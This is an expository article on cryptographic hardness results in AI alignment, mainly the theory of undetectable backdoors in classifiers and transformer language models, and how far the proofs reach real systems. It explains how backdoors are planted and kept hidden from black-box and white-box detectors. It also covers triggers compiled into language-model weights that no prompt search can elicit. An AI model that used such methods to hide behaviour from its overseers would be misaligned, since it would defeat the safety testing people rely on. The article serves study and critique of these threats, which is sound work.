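# Hardness Results in AI Alignment and Whether They Predict Practical Failure

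## What a hardness result proves and how it can miss a real system

In computer science, a hardness result is a theorem that no efficient algorithm can carry out some task, usually assuming that some better-studied problem is also hard. In cryptography, such results are the main reason to believe that an eavesdropper cannot read an encrypted message. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, now has hardness results too, but in these the defender faces the infeasible task, rather than the attacker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that whoever trains a classifier can hide a backdoor in it that can change its answer on any input and that no efficient test will find. Other theorems concern filters that screen prompts for harmful requests, watermarks that mark text as machine-made,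 and checks that a developer has removed some data from a model.

A hardness theorem can be correct and still not apply to a particular model. It may be about models that an adversary built on purpose, or about problem sizes that no computer will ever reach. We need a few definitions to tell these cases apart.

### Efficient algorithms and negligible advantage

An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size n of its input. An algorithm that takes n^2 or n^5 steps is efficient, but one that takes 2^n steps is not. In cryptography, n is often a security parameter, a number such as a key length that the designer increases to make attacks harder. An amount is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every constant c, so 2^-n is negligible and 1/n^10 is not. An attack that works with probability 1/n^10 will probably succeed within about n^10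 tries, which is still polynomial. If an attack's chance of success is negligible, it remains negligible after any polynomial number of tries.

Many of the safety theorems are about telling two distributions apart. A distinguisher is an algorithm that receives a sample from one of them, for example a clean model or a backdoored one, and answers yes or no. Its advantage is the difference between its probabilities of answering yes in the two cases. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient distinguisher has only negligible advantage. They may still differ a great deal, and an algorithm with enough time could then detect the difference. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, contrast this with statistical closeness, where the distributions nearly coincide and even unlimited computing time gives a distinguisher almost no advantage.

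What the distinguisher can see also matters. Black-box access lets it submit inputs and read outputs, while white-box access gives it the complete description of the model, including all its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues use these terms for the access of the person looking for the backdoor, whereas machine learning security researchers usually use them for the attacker's access. A proof against white-box detectors also covers black-box ones, since anyone who has the weights can run the model, but a proof against black-box detectors does not necessarily cover white-box ones.

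### Worst-case, average-case and cryptographic hardness

A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs, which may be so rare that they never occur in practice. A problem is hard on average for a particular distribution of inputs if every efficient algorithm fails on a noticeable share of the inputs drawn from it.

Cryptographers need more than a high worst-case or average running time. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, recount an argument that Adi Shamir made in 1979. Suppose an attacker breaks a cipher quickly on two thirds of the keys and takes an enormous time on the rest. The attacker's expected running time is enormous, but the cipher is still worthless. The modern definition of a one-way function rules this out. Such a function f is easy to compute, but given f(x) for a random x, every efficient algorithm has only a negligible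 chance of finding an input that f maps to the same value, so none succeeds on even the easiest 1 percent of inputs.

Hardness is cryptographic when someone can quickly generate a hard instance together with its solution. For example, someone who picks x and publishes f(x), where f is a one-way function, already knows a solution to a problem that is infeasible for everyone else. A backdoor needs this asymmetry, which ordinary intractability does not supply. The existence of one-way functions implies P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions have no efficient algorithm, but nobody knows how to prove the converse. Bogdanov and Trevisan showed that one broad style of proof, in which the reduction fixes all its queries in advance, cannot derive average-case hardness from the worst-case hardness of NP-complete problems unless a widely held conjecture of complexity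 theory is false.

A reduction turns an algorithm for one problem into an algorithm for another. If any efficient backdoor detector could be turned into an efficient way to break a trusted cipher, then no such detector exists unless the cipher can be broken. The opening slides of MIT's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026), a course by Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, use reductions to show that a scheme is secure if an assumption holds or, for an impossibility result, that every scheme is insecure if the assumption holds. Reductions between average-case problems must also meet a condition due to Leonid Levin. The reduction must not give the first algorithm any instance much more often than that instance occurs in the distribution of the problem it solves, because the reduction could otherwise produce mostly the few instances where the algorithm fails.

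### Where the worst case comes in

Most of these theorems rest on problems that are hard on average, whereas NP-completeness only shows that a problem is hard in the worst case. Their conclusions therefore apply to typical instances as well as contrived ones. For example, when a malicious trainer runs the white-box procedure of Goldwasser and colleagues with fresh random numbers, the typical result defeats every efficient detector.

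The theorems consider the worst-case model or attacker, assuming someone who knows the relevant cryptography and sets out to use it. Marinov and Fitzgerald's lecture notes explain how this limits a theorem on prompt filters by Ball, Gluch and colleagues. For every honest pair of prompt source and model, there exists an adversarial replacement pair that gets harmful requests past the filter. This does not imply that an arbitrary deployed model is open to such an attack, because the malicious model is a new wrapper that the adversary builds around the honest one. Someone with good reason to trust the people who trained a model can therefore set the theorem aside. Someone without such reason can't rely on bad models being rare, because an adversary can build one deliberately.

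### From the worst case to the average case

There is good reason to be confident that random instances of one important problem, learning with errors (LWE), are hard. Oded Regev introduced LWE in 2005. It starts from a secret list s of n whole numbers modulo a prime p, which the solver must recover from many equations. Each equation consists of a random list a and a number b, where b is the inner product of a and s plus a small random error, all modulo p.

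Without the errors, Gaussian elimination easily finds the secret from about n equations. But elimination adds equations together, so any errors in them accumulate. *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (Regev, 2024, the revised text of the 2005 paper) shows the effect in the simplest version of the problem, modulo 2. Elimination then guesses a bit of the secret correctly with a probability only exponentially slightly above one half, so the solver has to repeat the procedure exponentially many times.

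Regev's main theorem connects LWE to lattices. A lattice is the grid of points reached by adding whole-number multiples of n basis vectors, and the classic hard task is to find a short nonzero vector in it, or just to estimate the length of the shortest one. If the LWE errors have typical size above 2√n, an efficient algorithm for random LWE instances gives an efficient quantum algorithm that approximates these lattice problems for every lattice, including the hardest. With the parameters of Regev's cryptosystem, the approximation is within a factor of about n^1.5.

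1. Take any lattice L and draw a polynomial number of its points from a very wide bell-shaped distribution around the origin. Wide sampling is easy, but the points are uselessly long.
2. Take a target point x close to the dual lattice, which consists of the vectors whose inner product with every point of L is a whole number. Each sampled point, combined with x, gives one linear equation modulo p for the coordinates of the dual lattice point nearest to x. Since x lies slightly off the dual lattice, the equation contains a small error. Since the samples are wide, its coefficients are almost uniformly random. It is an LWE equation.
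3. Give the equations to the LWE solver, which returns the coordinates and so the nearest point.
4. On a quantum computer, use this ability to find nearest points to prepare a certain superposition, apply the quantum Fourier transform and measure. The outcome is a point of L from a distribution less than half as wide as the one before.
5. Repeat until there are as many narrow samples as there were wide ones, and go back to step 2. After about 3n rounds the points are short.

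Step 2 is the most important step. The solver receives only random equations, whatever the lattice, so if random equations are easy to solve, no lattice can be hard. The method also needs the solver. Without it, the method finds nearest points only within a smaller radius, and step 4 returns samples that are wider than before.

The quantum step is odd in a proof about ordinary cryptography, and Regev explains why he could not remove it. The only evident way to make a test point near a lattice is to choose a lattice point and shift it slightly, but then one already knows the answer the nearest-point routine will give. A quantum computer can still use that answer to erase a register reversibly. Chris Peikert later found a classical reduction, but it covers only the length-estimating problem, and it needs an exponentially large modulus p unless one assumes that a non-standard lattice problem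 is hard.

Regev also proved that even distinguishing LWE equations from equations with random right-hand sides is as hard as finding the secret. This turns a claim about solving into one about indistinguishability, which is the form cryptographic proofs require. The hardness of LWE still depends on the conjecture that the lattice problems are hard in the worst case. Bogdanov and Trevisan point out that nobody has shown these particular problems to be NP-complete.

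### What the theorems assume

The alignment theorems rely on several assumptions, some of which require much more faith than others. Ranking these assumptions is partly a matter of judgement, because no chain of implications connects them all.

The mildest assumption is that one-way functions exist. Cubing a number modulo the product of two large primes is a standard candidate for one. Encryption and digital signatures both require one-way functions, and cryptographers can build signatures from any one-way function. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, and anyone can check it with the public key. The black-box backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues assumes only that one-way functions exist, so anyone who rejects that assumption must also reject cryptography as a whole.

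CLWE is the continuous form of LWE. A CLWE sample is a random Gaussian vector y together with the number γ⟨y, s⟩ + e modulo 1, where s is a secret direction, γ is a scale and e is a small error. The task is to distinguish such numbers from uniformly random ones. *Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) gave a quantum reduction from worst-case lattice problems to CLWE, and *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) gave a direct reduction from LWE.

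Fernandez (2026), in *Beyond LWE*, calls the quantum hardness of LWE a conjecture supported by reductions and the study of attacks. Two recent claims have challenged it. In April 2024 Yilei Chen announced an efficient quantum algorithm for LWE with certain parameters, but withdrew the claim that month after two researchers independently found a bug. In August 2026 Daniel Simon announced an efficient quantum algorithm for a related problem, which would have had similar consequences. Within days critics found a counterexample to one of his lemmas, and three cryptographers then proved that his procedure discards too much information to work. Simon has not withdrawn the claim, but Fernandez finds that his reply does not remove the obstruction. LWE is also a family of problems that are not all equally hard, as the title of *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples*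 (2026) shows.

Planted clique is a weaker foundation. The problem starts with a graph on n points in which a coin toss decides whether each pair is joined. Someone may then have secretly chosen k points and joined all of them to one another, and the task is to tell whether this happened. Once k exceeds roughly 2 log₂ n, the planted group is almost certainly the only one of its size, so it can be detected in principle, but the known polynomial-time algorithms need k to be around √n or more. In *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, Berthet and Rigollet (2013) described this gap, assumed that no efficient algorithm works when k is well below √n, and derived the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a weak signal along an unknown direction with few nonzero coordinates. Brennan and Bresler (2019) later showed in *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* that milder forms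 of this assumption, which cover only smaller cliques, also give tight bounds for sufficiently sparse signals. One of the white-box backdoors relies on the hardness of sparse PCA.

An algorithm can find a planted clique in quasi-polynomial time, about n^(log n) steps up to a constant in the exponent, as *Higher degree sum-of-squares relaxations robust against oblivious outliers* (2022) notes. Doubling n from 1,024 points to 2,048 raises n^(log₂ n) from 2^100 to 2^121. If a problem takes 2^n steps, the same doubling squares the attacker's work. So although planted clique is hard on average, as far as anyone knows, it doesn't provide the security margin that cryptographers normally want.

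Sequential squaring is a different kind of assumption. It underlies time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set number of sequential steps to open. As Marinov and Fitzgerald describe the standard construction, the sender picks two primes p and q and hides a message behind the number r^(2^t) modulo pq. The sender knows the primes, so he can shrink the exponent first and finish almost at once. Everyone else has to square r, square the result, and so on t times, and the assumption is that a thousand processors in parallel would be hardly faster than one. The puzzle is designed to be solvable, and the assumption rules out only shortcuts, such as factoring pq. It is therefore at least as strong as the assumption that factoring is hard, and a large quantum computer would defeat it.

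Indistinguishability obfuscation, the most demanding technique, scrambles programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the scrambled versions of any two programs that have equal size and compute the same function. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this guarantee is too weak to make a backdoor undetectable to a white-box detector if the technique is applied naively. The guarantee doesn't cover a clean classifier and a backdoored one because they compute different functions.

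### One secret input

A toy example shows how much depends on access. A clean program answers "no" to every 128-bit input. A second program does the same, except that it answers "yes" to one input s, which its author chose at random and kept secret.

There are 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38. A tester who tries a billion of them at random finds s with probability of about 3 in 10^30. Choosing inputs cleverly does not help, because the two programs give identical answers until a query hits s, so the tester learns only which inputs to cross off. This bound follows from counting alone, without any cryptographic assumption, and it holds even for a tester with unlimited computing power between queries.

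A tester who can read the code will easily find both the backdoor and its trigger if the programmer wrote the comparison with s directly into the program. The programmer can instead store f(s) for some one-way function f, and have the program apply f to each input and compare the results. The tester can still see the suspicious comparison and delete it, but can no longer work out s. Goldwasser and colleagues' signature-based backdoor is similar. They do not hide the signature check from someone who inspects the network, but that person still cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Hiding the existence of a backdoor from someone who reads the weights is much harder, and they use CLWE and sparse PCA for that.

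How hard s is to find also depends on its length and how it was chosen. With a 20-bit secret there are only about a million inputs, so a billion random tests would almost certainly find s. If the author picked his birthday instead of a random string, a tester who tried likely strings first might need only a few thousand guesses.

### Five questions for any hardness theorem

Whether a hardness theorem applies to a given system depends on who chooses the model, who chooses the input, which distribution is hard and at what sizes, and what access the defender has.

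In the white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and plants a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers. But these theorems assume a malicious trainer, so they don't establish how likely ordinary training is to produce the same kind of backdoor by accident.

An average error rate is informative only when nobody with an interest in the outcome chooses the inputs. The same paper gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier and tests it on past applications. The test is reliable for ordinary customers but useless against one who has paid the trainer to learn which final digits of the requested amount guarantee approval.

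Readers can easily overlook the distribution over which a problem is proved hard. An undetectability proof compares backdoored models with a reference distribution of clean ones, and in the white-box theorems the clean models are networks with a single hidden layer of random features. Goldwasser and colleagues call this part of their work a proof of concept, since practitioners usually optimise the random starting weights by gradient descent. Bogdanov and Trevisan found a similar gap in complexity theory at large, where researchers could say little about natural problems under natural distributions.

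Most hardness theorems are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as the input size n grows without limit. This can be far from any actual computation. In October 2026, for example, one of OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem called satisfiability needs exponential time. Popular AI (2026) noted in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the refutation does not make P equal to NP. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm behind the main theorem is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

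In November Anthropic presented a quasi-polynomial quantum attack on module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure that makes cryptography faster. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the attack needs algebraic rings of extremely large degree, while the standardised schemes use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024. Even at the smallest standardised setting, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, according to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by CIRG, a group of cryptographers. Anthropic reported no better attack on lattices without that structure, the kind behind CLWE, and CIRG count its other findings as evidence in favour of those lattices. Conversely, a problem that is hard asymptotically can be easy at small sizes. One classical lattice attack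 takes about 2^(0.292d) steps in dimension d, which is infeasible at d = 1,000 but, leaving aside lower-order terms, well under a billion steps at d = 100.

A defender may have more than black-box or white-box access to a model. They may also have the training data, the random numbers used in training, or a record of the whole training run, and they may be able to change the model or its inputs as well as inspect them. A proof that no efficient detector succeeds applies only to detectors with the access it assumes, and it doesn't settle what a defender with more access could do.

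## How undetectable backdoors are built and what they assume

A proof that a backdoor is undetectable needs a definition of a clean model. Goldwasser and colleagues provided one by comparing an honest training procedure with a malicious one. Later papers have mostly extended their result by changing the honest procedure, and in several of them that change is also a weakness.

### The definition

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* defines a backdoor as two efficient algorithms. `Backdoor` is a training procedure that takes data and returns a classifier and a secret backdoor key. `Activate` takes any input x and the key, and returns a nearby input x′ that the classifier gives the opposite label. Nearby means within a fixed distance of x, measured either by the number of changed coordinates or by Euclidean distance. If the model outputs a number between −1 and 1 instead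 of a label, the key holder can push that number to either end.

An honest training procedure, Train, and Backdoor each use fresh random numbers on every run, so each produces a distribution over classifiers. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if these two distributions are computationally indistinguishable, whatever the data. A backdoor that is undetectable with respect to one training procedure can therefore be obvious with respect to another.

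If Train produces accurate classifiers, Backdoor must too, because otherwise a distinguisher could tell them apart by measuring accuracy. Backdoored inputs must therefore also be vanishingly rare in the ordinary data.

Goldwasser and colleagues also define non-replicability, which covers the case where outsiders see the backdoor in use. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. A backdoor is non-replicable if people who have seen many backdoored inputs, even ones they asked for, are no better at producing new adversarial examples than people who have only the model. The definition has to compare the two groups because models without backdoors also have adversarial examples.

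### Signatures: any model, black-box access

A simple backdoor can be built from a checksum. The trainer divides the input's coordinates into n groups and picks a secret pattern that labels each group odd or even. The trainer then adds a small circuit that overrides the model's output whenever the number of non-negative coordinates in every group matches that group's label. A given input matches a random pattern with probability 2^-n, but someone who knows the pattern can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one coordinate per group. One further coordinate determines which answer the circuit gives.

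The checksum has two weaknesses. Anyone who reads the network can see the pattern, and anyone who collects enough backdoored inputs can work it out. A digital signature removes the second weakness and part of the first. The backdoored model treats each input as a message w, a bit y and a string σ. If σ is a valid signature of w and y, the model outputs the answer y represents. Otherwise it passes the input to the original classifier. The backdoor key is the secret signing key. Its holder activates the backdoor by writing the desired y and a matching signature into the input.

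This changes at most n + 1 coordinates, where n is the length of the signature. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the signature would fit in the lowest bits of a small fraction of those values.

The proof of black-box undetectability relies on the original and backdoored models differing only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who finds such an input without the signing key has forged a signature, which no efficient algorithm can do with more than negligible probability. Reading the weights doesn't help the tester find such an input, because they contain only the public verification key.

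Non-replicability, the property that seeing backdoored inputs does not help anyone find a new adversarial example, has a neater proof. Someone who has only the model can replace its verification key with one whose signing key they know, then make as many backdoored inputs as they like. They would learn just as much from these, so seeing the original backdoored inputs gives them no advantage. The only exception would be a new example containing a new signature that is valid under the original key, which would again be a forgery.

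This result holds for every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. It therefore applies to a customer who can only send queries to a model on someone else's server. But as the previous section explained, it does not hide the signature check from someone who can read the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a four-layer network can check one lattice-based signature, so the check need not make a deep network any deeper. They suspect that such a network would look fairly natural, but could not prove it.

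*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) builds the signature backdoor into image classifiers and also uses it defensively, for example to watermark a model and authenticate its users.

### Random Fourier features: white-box access under CLWE

To hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to a simple kind of network, due to Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht (2007). The trainer draws m random vectors g, each with d independent Gaussian entries, and a random phase b between 0 and 1 for each. Each pair gives one feature of the input x:

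cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b))

Training leaves these features fixed and sets only the weights of the output layer. The label is the sign of the weighted sum of the features.

The malicious trainer changes one step. He picks a secret vector k, the key, and draws each g so that its inner product with k is very close to a half-integer, such as −1.5, 0.5 or 3.5. To activate the backdoor, he adds k to the input.

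If a feature has ⟨g, x⟩ + b = 0.1 and ⟨g, k⟩ = 3.5, its value before k is added is cos(0.2π), about 0.81. Adding k turns 0.1 into 3.6, and cos(7.2π) is about −0.81. The cosine repeats every 2π, so the 3 in 3.5 has no effect, and the remaining half turn reverses the sign. Every feature changes sign this way, whichever half-integer its ⟨g, k⟩ is. The weighted sum therefore changes sign, and so does the label, whatever the output weights are.

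The inner products are only close to half-integers. With 3.501 in place of 3.5, the feature becomes −0.805 instead of −0.809. If many such errors add up, they could keep the label from flipping on an input whose weighted sum was already near zero. The proof therefore assumes that on every valid input the sum differs from zero by at least 1 divided by some polynomial in m. The trainer can then make the inner products accurate enough that the errors don't prevent the flip. Where the assumption fails, the proof doesn't guarantee that the label flips.

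The tampered vectors lie in thin, evenly spaced slices perpendicular to k, which is why cryptographers call their distribution Gaussian pancakes. In all other directions they look like ordinary Gaussian vectors. Someone who knows k can see the slices immediately, but distinguishing the vectors from ordinary ones without k is as hard as CLWE, and so as hard as worst-case lattice problems.

A detector that could tell backdoored networks from honest ones would also solve the pancake problem. Given vectors of unknown origin, one could use them as a network's first layer, train the output layer in the normal way and run the detector on the result. The network would be exactly an honest one if the vectors were ordinary, and exactly a backdoored one if they were pancakes. This works because every step after the random draw is honest and efficient and needs no knowledge of k. For the same reason,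 the argument holds even if the detector sees the training data and the random numbers.

The key can be sparse, so that activating the backdoor changes few coordinates. The trainer hides a small pancake problem in randomly chosen coordinates and fills the rest with ordinary Gaussian numbers. But this lowers the dimension of the lattice problem behind the proof. If an input has 10,000 coordinates and the key changes 100 of them, the lattice problem has a dimension of only about 100. Computers can solve lattice problems of that size, so the proof would give no assurance that the backdoor is undetectable.

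Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. Anyone who sees an input before and after activation can subtract one from the other to get the key. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) has since implemented the construction in working code.

### Random ReLU features: white-box access under sparse PCA

The other white-box construction uses ReLU features, which equal ⟨g, x⟩ when that number is positive and 0 otherwise. The network averages the features and outputs yes if the average exceeds a threshold. The malicious trainer draws the vectors g from a Gaussian distribution whose variance along a secret sparse direction s is slightly too high, 1 + θ instead of 1. Detecting this extra variance is the sparse PCA problem. The trainer activates the backdoor by adding a multiple λ of s to the input.

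If ⟨g, x⟩ has standard deviation σ, the average feature is about 0.4σ. For an ordinary input of length 1, σ is 1, so the average is about 0.4. If θ = 1, λ = 2 and x is at right angles to s, the variance rises to 1 + 4 × 2 = 9, so σ is 3 and the average is about 1.2. This increase pushes a no to a yes, but the backdoor cannot do the reverse.

The guarantee is also weaker than under CLWE because the detector's advantage, though it tends to zero as the network grows, is not negligible in the cryptographic sense (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*).

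### What the key is worth

An undetectable backdoor is not necessarily useful to its owner, since outsiders may do the same damage without the key. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) therefore define a backdoor's strength, which compares the adversarial examples that the key gives with the best that an efficient outsider can find. The key is an advantage only if the strength is above 1. They report that the CLWE construction has a strength below 1, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

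A likely reason is that the cosine features change over distances much shorter than the key, which has a length of at least 2. Averaged over the random draw of g and b, the correlation between a feature's values at two inputs a distance r apart is e^(−2π²r²), which is about 0.007 at r = 0.5 and less than 10^-8 at r = 1. So an outsider who moves an input by 1 in a random direction gets features that are almost unrelated to the old ones. Unless the training data happen to fix the output near the new point, the label there is close to a coin toss. After a few tries, the outsider has probably flipped the label with a change at most half as long as the key.

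The ReLU construction seems to have a similar problem, because its average feature depends almost entirely on the length of the input. In the example above, adding 2 units in another direction at right angles to x raises the variance to 5 and the average to about 0.9. The threshold has to be near 0.4 for ordinary inputs to fall on both sides of it, so this change also turns a no into a yes without any key.

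None of this affects the proofs of undetectability, and the owner of a CLWE key can still flip the classification of almost any input in one step without consulting the model. But it does weaken one conclusion Goldwasser and colleagues drew. They argued that if some training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, an undetectable backdoor for it would yield a classifier that looks robust although every input has an adversarial example nearby. They also expected planted changes to be far smaller than natural adversarial ones. For random Fourier features, honestly trained classifiers apparently aren't robust at the relevant distance. The argument is stronger for the signature backdoor, where an outsider cannot find any of the planted examples, but there it applies only to a certifier with black-box access.

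### Obfuscated circuits and triggers that nobody can elicit

In 2024 Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to a wider class of neural networks and to language models. Eggen and colleagues describe the method as converting a network into a Boolean circuit, adding a cryptographic backdoor, and converting the result back into a network. The method relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which cannot hide a backdoor by itself because a backdoored model computes a different function from a clean one.

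Cryptographers usually get around this limit with a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a random one. The backdoored program applies the generator to part of its input and compares the result with a stored string. If the stored string is random, almost certainly no seed produces it, so the comparison never succeeds and the program computes the same function as it would without the comparison. Obfuscation then hides whether the comparison is there. The trainer can now replace the random string with a generator output whose seed he knows. He can trigger the backdoor by putting that seed in the input, and no efficient algorithm can detect the replacement.

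The argument works only if the clean program has also been obfuscated. This is Bogdanov and colleagues' main objection to the 2024 result, since it means that even honestly generated models must contain neural-network versions of obfuscated circuits. Nobody trains models like that today, and obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use. A defender who found an obfuscated circuit in a model could not tell whether it contained a backdoor, but would have good reason to reject the model anyway.

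In 2024, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues aimed for a different guarantee. They compiled cryptographic functions into the weights of transformer language models so that no efficient adversary can elicit the backdoored behaviour, even with access to all the weights. Eggen and colleagues note that this falls short of full white-box undetectability. The defender is like the tester in the earlier toy example, who sees the stored value f(s) but can't recover s. This still seriously limits safety testing, because no feasible amount of searching for prompts would provoke the bad behaviour.

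### Pre-trained image classifiers

Most downloaded models have gone through long training, and nobody can write down the distribution of the resulting weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) therefore constructs its own reference distribution.

Their attack starts from a clean image classifier and changes only the fully connected layers at its end. In each of these layers, it picks some columns of the weight matrix and adds Gaussian noise, which they call dither, and a random multiple of a secret sparse direction to each. A small optimised change to the image shifts the network's internal representation along the first secret direction. The altered columns pass this signal from layer to layer until it raises the score of the attacker's chosen class.

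The reference model is the same classifier with the dither but without the secret directions. After subtracting the original weights and rescaling, each altered layer contains samples from an ordinary Gaussian distribution in the reference model, or from one with extra variance along a sparse direction in the backdoored model. Telling the two distributions apart is exactly the sparse PCA problem. The proof covers a constant number of layers. As in the 2022 ReLU construction, it shows that the detector's advantage tends to zero, but not that it is negligible.

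Choudhary and colleagues count a noisy copy of the original classifier as clean because, in their view, whether a model is backdoored depends only on its behaviour. They assume that the original prefers its top class by a clear margin on almost all of the data, and that the added noise is too weak to overcome this margin. The noisy copy then gives the same labels as the original on that data, so any sound detector has to pass it. A detector that passes the noisy copies must also pass most of the backdoored models.

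This argument has two gaps. First, the paper refers to agreement on every input, but its lemma covers only inputs with enough margin. In the experiments, the two models agreed on between 97.17 and 99.97 percent of samples. Second, the margin assumption is about ordinary data, but backdoors operate on inputs with a trigger, which are not ordinary.

The more important gap is that the theorem does not rule out a test that separates noisy models, backdoored or not, from normally trained ones. Eggen and colleagues object that the noisy copies do not follow any naturally occurring distribution of weights. A model repository has no particular need to accept classifiers with unexplained noise in their weights. Rejecting them all would raise false alarms on the theorem's reference models, but hardly anyone uploads such models. If the original weights are public, comparing them with the uploaded copy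 shows that someone has changed the weights, though not why.

Eggen and colleagues keep the natural reference distribution but do not prove that their backdoor is undetectable. They find the direction, already learned by the network, that best separates its internal representations of two classes. They keep only the largest entries of this direction and increase the variance of one layer's weights along it. An optimised change to an image then makes the network classify it as the other class.

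The paper shows that detection amounts to a hypothesis test between two unknown distributions of weights, and conjectures that this test is intractable in practice. The hardness of sparse PCA does not settle whether it is, because that result applies to independent Gaussian samples with a hidden direction, and the paper acknowledges that the weights of a trained layer depend on one another. The direction is also not random, so a defender with some images of each class could compute similar directions and measure the variance along them. Experiments would be needed to tell whether a planted increase in variance would stand out from what training produces by itself.

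### Statistical undetectability in deep networks

Bogdanov and colleagues obtain a proof for deep networks, and one that holds even against detectors with unlimited computing power. It applies to networks that meet three constraints:

1. The first layer is a random Gaussian matrix A that turns n input numbers into a smaller number m, and training leaves it frozen.
2. The rest of the network neither magnifies nor shrinks differences by much. The ratio between its greatest and least magnification is its distortion, β.
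3. The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values.

They defend each constraint as reasonable. Random projections are a common way to compress data because they roughly preserve distances, and some researchers deliberately limit magnification to make networks more robust. But the constraint on distortion excludes standard ReLU layers, which erase all differences among negative numbers. It also excludes any later layer that compresses its input, and an ordinary classifier has to compress at some point to reach a handful of classes. The theorem is therefore a better fit for networks that turn images into long lists of numbers for comparison than for classifiers.

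The key z is a random list of n entries, each 1 or −1. The trainer draws the rows of A so that Az is extremely close to zero. For any input x, the first layer then gives almost the same result for x and x + z, and the later layers cannot magnify the small difference by much. If an outsider finds two inputs with nearly equal outputs, A must map their difference close to zero, because the later layers cannot shrink a large difference to a small one. Finding such a difference is as hard as solving worst-case lattice problems.

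An honest random matrix almost always maps some lists of 1s and −1s this close to zero, though nobody can find them efficiently. When the trainer plants such a list, a matrix with twice as many of them as another becomes twice as likely to come up. If all matrices had the same number, planting would not change the distribution. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number varies very little from one matrix to another, so the planted matrix looks normal. In effect, the trainer adds nothing unusual to the model, but knows a list of a kind that honest models also contain.

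Up to logarithmic factors, they prove that:

- no detector has an advantage greater than about √(m/n);
- the strength of the backdoor is at least about 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)).

With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the bound on the advantage is about 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms, and the strength is about 10^27 divided by β. Adding layers can greatly reduce this strength. A leaky ReLU layer with the usual slope of 0.01 for negative numbers can multiply β by 100, so ten of them can reduce the guaranteed strength to about 10^7. At small sizes the bounds are too weak to be useful. The paper's demonstration compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers, for which √(m/n) is 0.57 and the bound on strength is below 1 even before dividing by β. Its experiments found much stronger backdoors than the theorem guarantees, but with keys for which the statistical guarantee no longer holds.

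An advantage of 0.1 is also far from negligible, and the paper shows that an efficient test nearly achieves the bound. Planting a backdoor removes a little of the matrix's randomness, which lowers the sum of its squared entries by about 100 out of a million in this example. In a single model, that shortfall is hard to see because the sum has a standard deviation of about 1,400. Over 800 models from the same dishonest trainer, the combined shortfall would be about two standard deviations of the total.

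The owner of this key can do less than the owner of a 2022 key. He can make x and x + z collide, but he cannot force a label of his choice. He also cannot make one person's photograph match that of another person he picks, because the key pairs x only with x + z, where z is a fixed noise pattern. Bogdanov and colleagues say that collisions could cause false or missed matches in sensitive systems. They also suggest a benign use, in which the trainer proves that a model is his by revealing z, which anyone can check with two queries.

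### The reference distributions compared

A reference distribution matters in practice because it determines how much a defender would lose by rejecting every model in it. Refusing all models with obfuscated circuits would lose nothing today, and refusing models with unexplained noise in their weights would lose little. Refusing every network with a frozen random first layer would exclude some honestly trained models, but none of the leading language models. Only the black-box signature result rules out this defense, since it applies to whatever model the trainer would otherwise have delivered.

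| Construction | Assumption | Detector's access | Models covered | Reference distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | One-way functions exist | Black-box | Any | Models from any honest training procedure |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | Worst-case lattice problems are hard, through CLWE | White-box | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Honest runs of the same algorithm on the same data |
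| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU features | Planted clique is hard, through sparse PCA | White-box | One hidden layer of random ReLU features | The same network with ordinary Gaussian weights |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Indistinguishability obfuscation | White-box | Networks and language models with obfuscated circuits | Honest models that also contain obfuscated circuits |
| Draguns and colleagues | Security of the cryptographic functions in the weights | White-box, but only for eliciting the behaviour | Transformer language models with compiled modules | None |
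| Choudhary and colleagues | Sparse PCA is hard; clear margins on most data | White-box | Pre-trained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | The pre-trained weights plus Gaussian noise |
| Eggen and colleagues | A conjecture, without a reduction | White-box, without a clean copy | Trained image classifiers | Normally trained networks |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | None for undetectability; worst-case lattice problems for strength | White-box, with unlimited computing power | Deep networks that meet the three constraints | Honest training on a frozen random first layer |

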